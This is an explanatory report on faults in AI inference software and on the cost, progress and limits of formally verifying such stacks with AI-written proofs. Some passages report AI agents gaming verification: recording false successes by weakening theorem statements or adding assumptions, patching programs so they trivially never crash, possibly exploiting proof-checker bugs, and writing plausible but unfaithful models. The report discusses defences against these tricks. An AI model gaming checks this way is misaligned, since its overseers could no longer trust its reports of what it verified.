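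| Graph compiler | 116 wrong-output bugs in torch.compile; XLA's top-k error | Comparison with uncompiled code; user complaints | 9 to 18 days for XLA's error in Claude |
| Inference kernels | 53 of 300 reports; 38 bugs of all kinds found with TensorLean | Comparison with a reference, memory checkers, proofs | Not reported |
| Machine code, driver and firmware | No comparable public count | None published | Unknown |
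| Operating system | Not covered by these studies | None published | Unknown |
| Chip | About one faulty device in a thousand at Meta | Screening and repeated calculations | Until the operator removes the chip |

### Why the counts do not give a ranking

People report a crash that stops their work, but they may never notice a wrong number. The share of bug reports that concern wrong outputs can also depend heavily on which reports are counted. Li and colleagues screened 1,582 reports of torch.compile bugs, of which 253 (16%) concerned wrong outputs. The share was 41.3% among the reports that PyTorch's developers considered most urgent. That figure is higher partly because developers take silent errors seriously, and neither figure includes errors that nobody noticed.

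A count of raw reports would also treat mistaken, duplicate and unconfirmed ones as faults. Of those 253, Li and colleagues discarded 93 that developers had not confirmed, 34 duplicates and 10 whose cause remained unclear. In *False-Positive Bug Reports in Deep Learning Compilers*, Huang, Shen and colleagues examined 1,075 closed issues and discussions about two compilers and found many that came from wrong settings or misunderstandings.

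The studies also use different categories. Jiang and colleagues put 43.37% of vLLM's bug fixes under incorrect functionality, while Liu and colleagues put 13% of bugs in five engines under unexpected output. Much of the gap could arise because Liu and colleagues count failed features separately, and because the first figure covers fixes and the second covers reports. The choice of projects also affects the figures. In the sample of kernel libraries, 79 of the 300 reports came from bitsandbytes, and 47 of those were about installation or start-up. Excluding bitsandbytes raises the share of reports about wrong results from 17.67% to 19.9%.

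Researchers have also tested some layers far more than others. They have repeatedly run test generators on TVM, PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, and have applied the kernel provers mainly to popular libraries such as FlashAttention. *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024), a survey, notes that studies of compiler bugs had not yet covered XLA, which caused one of the faults in Claude a year later.

Closed layers such as ptxas and libcuda are the hardest to compare, because outsiders cannot trace a wrong result to a particular line of source code or check what a new version fixed. The kernel study records driver problems mainly as version incompatibilities, which give little evidence about errors inside the drivers. AI companies also rarely publish details of their own incidents. Anthropic says it shared more than usual about its infrastructure because of the scope and complexity of the problems.

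Finally, counting bugs gives each one equal weight. An error in an unusual setting of one operator may never reach a user, while a routing mistake affected one in six Sonnet 4 requests at its peak.

### What order the evidence supports

Gu and colleagues provide the best comparison because they counted only silent errors and classified them all in the same way. Even there, the top three shares are too close to rank. In a sample of 70, a share of about 30% has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points, so serving engines' lead over model code and kernels could be chance. The sample has no separate category for graph compilers, but PyTorch's record suggests that they belong with the top three, since nearly half of the project's high-priority reports concerned torch.compile.

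There is stronger evidence that ordinary programming errors cause more reported faults than rounding does. Numerical precision alone accounts for 19.4% of the causes Gu and colleagues identified. In torch.compile, at most 19 of the 116 wrong-output bugs (16%) came from numerical instability or mismatched precision. In the kernel libraries, incorrect numerical computation caused 8 of the 300 problems. The rest were mistakes such as a wrong index, a stale graph or a misread setting. Proofs in exact arithmetic can detect such mistakes if they cover the affected code.

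Rounding affects almost every answer, but developers expect small differences and seldom report them as bugs. Rounding has also caused neural network verifiers to issue false certificates, though mostly for networks or inputs that researchers had adjusted to produce that result.

Serving engines, model code, graph compilers and kernels therefore have the most reported faults in the available counts, in no particular order. Numerical precision caused fewer of the reported faults. Chip defects can't be ranked with these because they affect individual devices rather than every copy of a program. Request routing has only one well-documented case, but it affected more requests than either of the other Claude faults is known to have affected. Machine code, drivers and firmware can't be ranked because there are no counts for them, and this isn't evidence that they have fewer errors.

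## How much work would a verified inference stack take?

Nobody has verified a complete inference stack, so any estimate of the work has to come from smaller projects. seL4 took 25 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or about 2.9 person-years per thousand lines. That rate gives a first estimate for proofs written by people, but in 2026, AI agents wrote most of the proof text for several large projects.

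### Counting the lines

The total depends mostly on which code you count. Karpathy's llama2.c, a teaching program, runs small Llama 2 models for one user on an ordinary processor, without a GPU, from a single C file of about 700 lines. A production stack has a serving engine, PyTorch, a graph compiler, kernel libraries and a GPU driver. A million lines is a round and probably low estimate for these together. The table applies seL4's rate to llama2.c, the production stack, the kernel source that TensorLean's developers examined, and the Linux kernel.

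| Code | Lines | Person-years at seL4's rate |
|---|---|---|
| llama2.c | 700 | 2 |
| GPU kernel source examined with TensorLean | 151,285 | 435 |
| Production stack without the operating system (assumed size) | 1,000,000 | 2,900 |
| Linux kernel | 40,000,000 | 115,000 |

Most of Linux is drivers and processor support that any one server never runs, so the last figure is far too high for a real project. But even 2,900 person-years would occupy 290 specialists for ten years. Fonseca points out in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that until recently very few people had the expertise to verify a large open-source project.

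Other projects have taken less work per line. Klein estimated that the seL4 team could repeat a similar verification in 8 to 10 person-years, because the tools and libraries already existed. CompCert's compilation algorithms are about 5,900 lines of Rocq, and writing and proving them took about 3 person-years. Microsoft's *Project Everest* describes EverCrypt, a cryptographic library with 23,000 lines of verified C and 18,000 of verified assembly, which took roughly 3 person-years.

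| Rate taken from | Person-years per 1,000 lines | Person-years for a million lines |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, whole project | 2.9 | 2,900 |
| A second kernel by the same team | 0.9 to 1.1 | 920 to 1,150 |
| CompCert | 0.5 | 510 |
| EverCrypt | 0.07 | 73 |

These rates differ by a factor of about 40, so the kind of code matters as much as the amount. A cryptographic routine turns input bytes into output bytes, and a short formula defines the correct output. Few of these routines share data, whereas a kernel such as seL4 consists largely of shared data that every system call can change. Even for cryptography, *Formally verifying industry cryptography* (2022) warned that verifying thousands of lines of highly optimised code usually takes months.

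An inference stack contains both kinds of code. A matrix product has a short specification, like a cipher, although thousands of GPU threads compute it. A serving engine's scheduler is more like seL4, because every request can change which memory the others use. At EverCrypt's rate, the 151,285 lines of GPU kernels would take 11 person-years instead of 435. A similar reduction is unlikely for the scheduler.

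### Why larger systems cost more per line

Multiplying a rate by a line count gives an accurate estimate only if the work per line stays constant as the code grows. In 2015, Matichuk and colleagues tested a related assumption on about 15,000 lemmas from the proofs of seL4 and two other large Isabelle projects. They measured the size of a statement by counting the definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly. Proof length grew roughly with the square of that size, so a statement that depends on twice as many definitions needs a proof about four times as long.

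The finding concerns single statements, and nobody has shown that it holds for whole systems. If it did, a million-line stack, 115 times the size of seL4, would take 115² times as much work to verify, or about 330,000 person-years.

seL4's invariants show how costs can grow this way. Each system call has to preserve each invariant. With 10 operations and 10 invariants there are 100 combinations to prove, and with 1,000 of each there are a million. But if the same 1,000 operations belong to 100 separate modules, each with 10 operations and 10 invariants of its own, only 10,000 combinations remain, plus the proofs about how the modules interact.

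The linear estimate is about right only if the modules barely interact. Parts of a serving engine are hard to separate. The scheduler, the attention kernels and the code that stores results from earlier tokens all depend on the same table of memory blocks, so an invariant about that table concerns all three.

### A stack built for verification

A team could instead write a small stack for one model on one type of GPU. It would need no graph compiler, because engineers would choose the kernels in advance, and no support for other models or number formats. An invented budget might look like this:

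| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Serving engine, with scheduler, tokeniser and sampler | 5,000 |
| Inference kernels | 10,000 |
| Replacement for NVIDIA's libcuda | 900 |
| Total | 15,900 |

Only the last figure comes from a real program, the one that Stapleton's coding agents wrote. The total would take 46 person-years at seL4's rate, or 84 if effort grew with the square of the size. The choice of formula changes this estimate by less than a factor of two, but it changes the estimate for a million lines by a factor of more than 100.

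The budget assumes that the operating system is seL4, so nobody has to verify one from scratch. It leaves out the kernel-level GPU driver that somebody would still need to write and verify for seL4, as well as the GPU's firmware and circuits.

A small stack would take less work to verify, but the operator would need new code and proofs for each new model design or type of GPU, and would give up optimisations that developers have added to other engines over years. A small stack therefore suits a service that changes rarely and needs high assurance better than a company that wants to serve every new model the week it comes out.

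### Programs proved never to crash

*Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) put the cost of seL4 at two to three times that of ordinary, low-assurance software. It proposed closing the gap by writing fewer lines of proof per line of code and by generating proofs automatically. Almost all the progress in 2026 came from automatic generation. Proofs became much longer, but people no longer wrote most of them.

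The largest example is a project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, which Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced in October. It builds on fuzzing, a kind of testing that feeds random bytes to a library and watches for crashes. Each fuzz test has a harness, a short program that passes the bytes to the library's functions. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turns these tests into theorems:

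1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one RISC-V program. It adds checks that turn memory errors and undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. A tool generates the theorem. For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program must end normally, however the modelled operating system responds and wherever it places the program's memory.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that instead.

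The project covered 239 entry points (one per harness) in 123 open-source libraries and exposed hundreds of bugs. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to try. Many harnesses also check results, for instance by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original. In that example, a proof that the program never fails also shows that the decompressed data always matches the original.

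Published figures for the total length of the proofs disagree. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) give 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, refers to a billion. The lower total is much more plausible, because it averages about 750,000 lines per entry point, close to the roughly 600,000 that Lim and colleagues report for a typical proof. A billion lines would average about 4.2 million. OpenNET gives the 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction.

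Each proof covers only the calls that its harness makes. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a function that copies the next part of a data stream into a buffer. In simplified form:

```
if (pos >= size) return 0;
if (len > size) len = size;    // should be size - pos
copy(buffer, data + pos, len);
pos = pos + len;
```

Suppose the stream has 64 bytes and a program calls the function twice to read 40 bytes each time. The second call starts at position 40 and copies 40 more bytes, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. The harness calls the function only once, from position 0, where the faulty line causes no error. The proof about the harness is correct, but other programs can still trigger the bug.

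Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that interpret the input bytes as a list of function calls, in any order the library permits. A proof about such a harness covers every program that uses the library correctly. They published such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for AI provers. Proofs about these harnesses are harder because the list of calls can be very long and each call can depend on what earlier calls left in memory.

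A serving engine would need a harder kind of proof harness, one that covers interactions between requests. A proof that the engine handles one request without crashing would not cover a second request that reuses the first one's memory, or a request that pauses halfway while another finishes.

The project also models a simpler computer than a production server, covering only single-threaded programs on RISC-V with no GPU. Serving engines use many threads. Much of vLLM is in Python, so a proof about the running program would also have to cover the Python interpreter. OpenNET reports that the project included an interpreter for part of Python, which Claude wrote in Rust.

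### An x86 program from start to finish

Most servers use x86 processors, whose instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V's. In mid-September 2026, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 began building a Lean model of x86 programs running under Linux. Six weeks later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete program, from the moment Linux loads it to its exit.

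Much of the difficulty lay in code that the programmer never sees. Linux programs normally use the standard library glibc, which sets up memory and chooses fast routines for the processor before the program's own code starts. Leip estimates that this start-up code runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as the simpler library in Anthropic and Theorem's work. It also calls a function that compares two pieces of text, which has 14 instructions and 4 branches in the simpler library but 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the glibc version for Zellic's test processor.

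The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. It allows a run to crash or get stuck during start-up, but limits what the run can do before then. The theorem assumes a specific processor, a Linux kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from other programs. The program is single-threaded and contains its own copy of glibc, whereas most programs load a shared copy when they start.

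This result is much smaller than Anthropic and Theorem's, but it removes an obstacle to verifying the part of an inference stack that runs on ordinary processors. Once a team has verified glibc's start-up code for a processor, it may be able to reuse that proof for other programs.

### Signal's encryption

The theorems above mostly show that programs don't fail. Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about a stronger property, the secrecy of messages in the messaging app Signal. The proofs are about the Arm machine code of libsignal, Signal's main library. They include proofs of forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secret again after an attacker has stolen its keys.

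An agent guided by people writes the specification in Lean. Other agents then search for proofs without help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean checks it against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, according to the technical paper. These rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of Arm instructions. The announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a less precise figure of "over three million lines".

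The proofs cover a small command-line program that uses libsignal for conversations between two people. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs leave out key generation and other parts of the library, and depend on assumptions about the underlying cryptography. The team put two old bugs back into test programs, and the system proved that each one broke a security theorem, which is evidence that the specification can detect real faults.

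| Project | Processor | Main property | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | RISC-V | 239 test programs never crash | The method, the machine model and audits of the patches |
| Zellic and V12 | x86 | One program ends as specified if its own code starts | Expert guidance for the AI models |
| Google DeepMind | Arm | Messages between two people stay secret and authentic | Guidance on the specification and review of flagged code |
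| Kaashoek and Zeldovich | RISC-V | Limits on what the xv6 system can print, among others | Two researchers' direction of the agents |

### Human effort and computing cost

xv6 provides the best comparison with seL4, because both are operating-system kernels. Its 6,657 lines would take 19 person-years at seL4's rate. Kaashoek and Zeldovich finished in 102 days. If both worked on nothing else, including weekends, that is about 0.6 person-years, or a thirtieth of the effort. Their proof also covers several cores, which seL4's finished proofs do not, though the two kernels' theorems are too different for an exact comparison.

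The xv6 proof has about 240 lines of Rocq per line of code, while the seL4 proof had 27 lines of Isabelle per verified line of C. Part of the difference comes from the xv6 proof working on machine code, and part probably comes from AI agents having less reason than people to keep proofs short.

At xv6's rates, a million-line stack would take about 84 person-years and 240 million lines of proof. Anthropic and Theorem's project has already produced text on that scale, but its 239 proofs are separate, whereas an inference stack's proofs would have to fit together. If proof length grew with the square of code size, the stack would need 36 billion lines of proof.

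Other projects report very different speed-ups. Slides from Lean (2026) describe a proof about a component of Move, a programming language for blockchains. The component checks that programs use references to data safely. The proof took 27 working days with AI, four to five times faster than the estimated five to six months without it. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speed-up, but for the narrower task of translating Rocq developments into Lean and proving the translations correct. Such translation could help with the mismatch between the proof assistants used for seL4 and CompCert.

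AlphaProof Code's work on Signal took four weeks, according to EconoTimes, and the agents flagged about 1% of the code for closer human review. The same share of a million-line stack would be 10,000 lines.

People would also have to review the specifications. TensorLean needed about one line of specification for every 15 lines of kernel source. At that ratio, a million-line stack would have about 68,000 lines of specification. A reviewer who reads 100 lines an hour would need 680 hours, or about four months of full-time work. The scheduler would probably need longer specifications than the kernels, and writing a specification takes longer than reading it. Even so, this work would take far less than 2,900 person-years.

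Computing costs are harder to estimate. Suppose each line of proof takes 15 tokens and a model costs $25 per million tokens written. Writing 240 million lines once would then cost $90,000. Agents also make failed attempts and read error messages, so suppose the true cost is 100 times higher, or $9 million. That is still only the cost of 30 person-years at $300,000 each. With 36 billion lines, the same assumptions give $1.35 billion, so the stack would still need to be divided into modules even if proofs were cheap to write.

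Token prices may also rise. Fonseca argues that now is an ideal time for such experiments because AI companies are subsidising tokens. Lim and colleagues list lower token costs among the improvements that Anthropic and Theorem's approach still needs.

Agents also need supervision, because they sometimes pass a check without doing the work. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, whose agents proved two libraries correct without changing the libraries' executable code. People wrote the statements about what each function must do, and the agents could change only the proofs between them. The system still recorded false successes, so automatic checks reject any change that weakens a statement or adds an assumption. These checks stop only the tricks that somebody anticipated. Anthropic and Theorem similarly penalised patches, since an agent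 could otherwise rewrite a program so that it trivially never crashed.

### Proving it again after a change

Serving software changes constantly, and a theorem about one version doesn't automatically cover the next. For seL4, updating the proof after a change took from under a week to about a person-year, depending on how many invariants the change affected.

Proofs about machine code are especially fragile because a new compiler version can move every instruction to a different address, even if the source code stays the same. With a verified compiler, a proof about the source would still hold after recompiling, but somebody has to redo or repair a proof about the compiled program for each build. Zellic's proof also depends on the processor, because glibc may choose different routines on a different processor.

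AI makes repeated proofs more practical. Anthropic and Theorem's system already generates a new theorem and proof whenever Claude patches a library, and Lean's slides also describe Claude repairing proofs. The remaining problem is delay, because if a new proof takes four weeks, as the first one for Signal did, and the engine changes every week, the running version will never have a proof. Most changes should need only small repairs, but a change to how the engine manages memory could affect many invariants at once.

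For some updates, a team can prove that the new version gives the same results as the old one, so the theorems about the old version carry over. Fonseca reports that Harmonic, a company that builds AI provers, used its agent to show that a faster version of a library for very large numbers was equivalent to the original. This method would work for inference kernels, but not for updates that change the results, such as a switch to a smaller number format.

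Reusing proofs would also save work. Many programs contain the same standard library, and Lim and colleagues mention sharing proofs between programs as a future improvement. Until that is possible, an update to a common library could require new proofs for everything that uses it.

### Checking millions of lines

A computer has to check the proofs, though nobody has to read them. If a proof assistant checks 100 lines a second on one processor core, a typical proof from Anthropic and Theorem's project would take 100 minutes. The 6.5 million lines for Signal would take 18 hours, and a stack with 240 million lines of proof would take four weeks.

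Independent proofs can run in parallel on many cores. Anthropic and Theorem's 239 proofs could all run at once. In a proof that joins several layers, changing a shared definition can force the computer to recheck everything that depends on it. Modules with stable interfaces also help here by letting the computer reuse earlier results for unchanged modules.

Fonseca puts faster checking first among the improvements that Lean needs for full-stack verification. Another problem, according to Lean's slides, is that tools for working out what must be proved from a program and its specification have not yet scaled inside proof assistants, in Rocq or in Lean. TensorLean avoids part of this problem by passing questions to automatic solvers.

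### Will it become affordable?

In December 2025, Kleppmann forecast in *Prediction* that AI would make formal verification mainstream. One reason was that a proof checker rejects a language model's mistakes and makes it try again, so people don't have to check its work line by line. Another was that AI increases the demand for proofs, since companies produce more code than people can review. Eleven months later, Keles thought the forecast had come true, citing the rise in verification start-ups and Anthropic's project.

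Keles is nonetheless wary of the word "verified", since verified systems can still have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a related objection in *The proof is in the spec*, where they discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Cherny had asked Claude to describe a software library in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run doesn't establish whether the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions.

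This objection is stronger for an inference stack than for most software. These projects model Arm and RISC-V, which have published descriptions of what each instruction does. NVIDIA publishes no such description of its machine code, so faster provers would have no reliable description to prove theorems about at that layer. Specifications for the other layers also need decisions that only people can make, such as how much rounding error to allow.

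A verified inference stack would still need tests. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that write security software in SPARK, and their code has to pass four kinds of check. Proof is the strongest, but only tests against other organisations' programs show whether the software can communicate with them. The project also measures running times, because its proofs don't cover timing leaks. An inference stack would need similar tests, such as comparisons with a second inference engine.

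Size may decide which projects go ahead first. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines a lower-risk, though still expensive, investment with current or emerging AI tools, and those of over a million lines a riskier one. The 151,285 lines of GPU kernels and the small purpose-built stack are each under 200,000 lines, while a complete production stack is over a million.

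## What must still be trusted when every proof is finished?

Suppose every layer, from the serving engine to the chip design, has a proof that a proof assistant has checked. The conclusion would still depend on several unproved assumptions. The specifications must describe the right behaviour, and the formal models must match the real hardware and network. The proof assistant must work, and so must the tools that turn proved code into a running program. The server must also have loaded the weights and programs that the proofs are about. seL4's and CompCert's developers list assumptions like these, and some of theirs turned out to be false. Similar assumptions have also failed in other verified systems.

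### Bugs at the edges of verified servers

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that clients see the copies as consistent, in a precisely defined sense. The researchers read the code and tested it with a tool that duplicates and reorders network packets, cuts disk writes short and returns false errors from the operating system. They found 16 bugs:

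| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi expected a single network read to return a whole request, and crashed if it returned part of one |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool accepted programs after the prover had crashed |
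| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

The protocols are the rules by which the servers agree, and they are notoriously hard to implement. The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol errors. In four mature systems without proofs, 12 of 555 sampled bugs reported within a year were protocol errors.

The connecting code in such systems is typically only a few hundred lines long, but mistakes there can be serious. When a Verdi server restarts, it loads a saved snapshot of its data. If the operating system refused to open the file, perhaps because too many files were open, the recovery code treated the snapshot as missing. The server then answered as if the earlier operations had never happened. The protocol proof was still valid, but it depended on the recovery code returning the saved data.

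The IronFleet specification bug is more debatable. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off the code that discards duplicate requests, and IronFleet still passed verification. If a client repeats "add 1" because it received no reply, the modified server could add 2. IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification allowed this but did not consider it a bug, because their definition of consistency didn't forbid it. They added a comment to the source code to warn readers.

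Fonseca and colleagues also wrote tests for only the unproved parts, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Similar tests could check an inference engine, since it also reads files from disk and requests from a network.

### What testing found in a verified compression library

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems covers every input smaller than a gigabyte:

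decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

This theorem would also be true of two functions that left the data unchanged, because it rules out lost data but doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author tested the library with a Claude agent. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up on code it knew was verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the verified code but exposed two bugs outside it.

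The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that allocates memory for compiled Lean programs. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes, which leaves room for the array's header. Sizes are 64-bit numbers, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The program reads a file into the resulting buffer as if it had room for n bytes, and can overwrite whatever comes next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file with an enormous size recorded in its header can trigger the error. Every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had the bug, and a fix was then awaiting approval.

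The other bug was in the code that reads ZIP headers, about which no theorems had been proved. The code tried to reserve as much memory as the header specified, and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the size in the header with the size of the file.

A proof about the header code could have exposed the crash, but no further proof about lean-zip would have exposed the runtime error. Those proofs treat a byte array as a mathematical object and assume that the runtime implements it correctly. TorchLean is also written in Lean, so it depends on the same runtime.

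### From proved code to a running program

Programs verified in Rocq are usually extracted to OCaml to run, as CompCert is. Even if the translation is right, the running program can fail for a reason the proof didn't cover. In one Verdi bug, a verified function listed the log entries that a slower server had missed, calling itself once for each entry. This is harmless in Rocq, where functions have unlimited memory. But when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the OCaml version ran out of stack space and crashed the server that was building the list.

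*Œuf* (Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues, 2018) replaces the extractor with a verified compiler for part of Rocq's language. The compiler first turns a function into a data structure, and a script generates a proof that the structure represents that function. Œuf then translates the structure into one of CompCert's intermediate languages, and CompCert's theorem covers the remaining translation to assembly code. Programmers can also verify the C code that handles input and output.

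Œuf reduces the dependence on extraction but does not eliminate it, because the ordinary extractor produced the Œuf compiler. An extraction error could matter only if it made that compiler generate wrong code.

Proofs about machine code, such as Kaashoek and Zeldovich's for xv6, remove the need to trust the extractor and the compiler. Keles points out that the trusted base is still large, since someone has to check the model of the processor and, for an ordinary program, the model of how Linux runs it.

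### When the checker accepts a false proof

IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, shows how a checking process can fail without any error in its logic. NuBuild ran a verifier on each file and read its output. When the underlying prover crashed, the verifier printed the number of errors found so far, which could be zero, and then reported the crash. Because NuBuild stopped reading after the error count, it could accept any program, even one that asserted `false`.

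Fonseca and colleagues noticed this only because incompatible libraries prevented the prover supplied with IronFleet from starting. They also found that if a user interrupted the verifier on Linux or macOS, it reported that the files had passed. They recommend routinely checking that the tools reject a false claim when run on the same machines that will build the final program.

Errors in a proof assistant's kernel, its central checker, are rarer and more worrying. A soundness bug lets someone prove a false statement, from which any other statement follows, including "this program is correct". Rocq's developers keep a public list of its critical bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé thought a developer was unlikely to prove something false by accident, but that reasoning applies less well to an AI agent that tries thousands of proofs until the checker accepts one. According to Keles, people discussing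 new Lean proofs now consider the possibility that a language model has exploited such a bug.

The usual defence against errors in a proof checker is a second, separately written checker that rechecks every step of the finished proof. A false theorem then gets through only if the same proof exploits an error in both programs. Keles reports that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs. It compares the submitted proof with a separate, trusted statement of the theorem, so an agent can't succeed by changing what it was supposed to prove. Neither precaution helps if the trusted statement is wrong.

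### Models of the wrong system

People introduced earlier errors into processor models by misreading or simplifying the hardware. Language models now write formal models too, and they can produce a plausible description that doesn't match the system they were asked to model. Tolmach and Klaus describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to model how etcd, a widely used database, implements the Raft protocol. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every automatic check but reflected little of etcd's implementation.

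In the same set of experiments, leading language models scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code. One formal model of another database kept old votes that the real program overwrites, so a theorem about elections could be validly proved for that model and still be false for the program.

Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, recommend translating code into the proof language with a fixed program instead of a language model. An easier safeguard is to run the formal model and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results. For a GPU, this would resemble Xie and colleagues' tests of MMA-Sim and would miss the same kinds of errors.

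### True theorems that guarantee little

A theorem can also be true but vacuous because its premise can never hold, like the one about CakeML's compiler. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the study of this problem to Beer and colleagues, who published a detection method in 2001, and reports that commercial model checkers now look for it routinely.

AI tools can introduce the same fault when they translate a claim into logic. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a 2026 benchmark, in which researchers gave such a tool the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool wrote a theorem in which x had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met and Lean can prove the theorem even though the original claim is false.

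Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often verified code from language models has a meaningful specification. They distinguish three ways in which such code can fail:

- The verifier rejects the proof.
- The verifier accepts it, but the proof has no connection to the specification. The program may have no postcondition, which is a statement of what must be true when a function returns.
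- The proof is connected to the specification, but the specification doesn't capture what the user wanted.

They illustrate the last kind with a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer is not negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

To test for missing connections, they reproduced another group's method of writing verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7 and the language Dafny. They then checked whether any postcondition used a definition from the separate specification file:

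| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those accepted, had any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Of those accepted, used a definition from the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For about nine in ten of the "verified" programs, Dafny had therefore proved facts such as termination, but nothing about what the program computes. Dafny worked as designed. The example in the prompt had no postcondition and put the expected results in tests. Dafny assumes such tests pass when it verifies a program, and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single "verified" figure.

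The last row of the table is a less reliable measure, because a useful postcondition written directly into the program, such as "the result is twice x", fails the check, while a definition that is always true passes it.

To study the third kind of failure, Vempaty and colleagues tested their own system, which rejects any proof that doesn't use the specification. They had it write Rust programs and ran hidden tests on those in which every component was verified. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 failed (11.5%), and on another, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8%). A weak specification is the most likely cause, though in some cases the translation to Rust or the tests themselves could be at fault.

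On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed checks on the specification itself. These checks include turning the postcondition into a program and seeing whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. The benchmarks consist of short programming exercises, and a complete specification for a serving engine's scheduler is much harder to write.

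### Is the server running what was proved?

Even a perfect proof does not help a customer whose request goes to a server running different software. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, lists this problem among the open problems for a research programme at ARIA, a British government research funding agency. Anyone relying on someone else's proof needs a good reason to believe that it applies to the system they are using.

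Cryptographic hashes solve part of the problem. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits. Changing one weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. If the developer publishes the fingerprint of the verified weights, the operator can hash the file on the server and compare the fingerprints. A match shows the files are identical, provided the hash function is secure, the hashing program is correct and nobody has replaced the published fingerprint. The hashing program is small enough to verify, and Mullen and colleagues used Œuf to build one for SHA-256, a common hash function.

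A customer on the other side of the internet can't run this check, and an operator could simply send back the expected fingerprint. Remote attestation has the hardware make the report instead:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret signing key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before running it. The chip updates a running record, which becomes the hash of the old record combined with the new fingerprint. Software can add to the record but cannot rewrite it.
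3. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the record. An operator therefore cannot reuse an old report.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the record with the one that the verified software would produce.

If everything matches, a chip with a genuine key started those programs in that order. To extend this to the weights, the engine has to hash them and add the result to the record. The engine should also create a new encryption key for the conversation and include the key's fingerprint in the signed report. Otherwise the report could come from one machine and the answers from another.

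Attestation has a trusted base of its own. The customer relies on the manufacturer to certify only genuine chips, and on the first program that runs, because nothing measures it beforehand. The signing key must also stay secret, because the operator has physical access to the machine and anyone who extracts the key can sign reports about software that never ran.

The record also covers only what was loaded at the start, so it stays the same if an attacker later takes control of the engine through a bug. Attestation identifies the program, and a proof can show that nobody is able to alter it while it runs. Neither detects a defective chip, which can sign an accurate report and still multiply incorrectly.

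The customer must also know which fingerprint to expect. If the proof is about machine code, the customer can compute the fingerprint by hashing the bytes the proof describes, but if it is about source code, the customer has to trust whoever compiled the code.

### The missing specification at the top

If all of these assumptions hold, the user knows that the answer came from this particular network, within the stated tolerance. But if the network gives dangerous medical advice, the verified machine will faithfully reproduce it. To rule out such advice, somebody would have to specify acceptable behaviour and prove that the ideal network meets that specification. Nobody has such a specification for a general-purpose language model.

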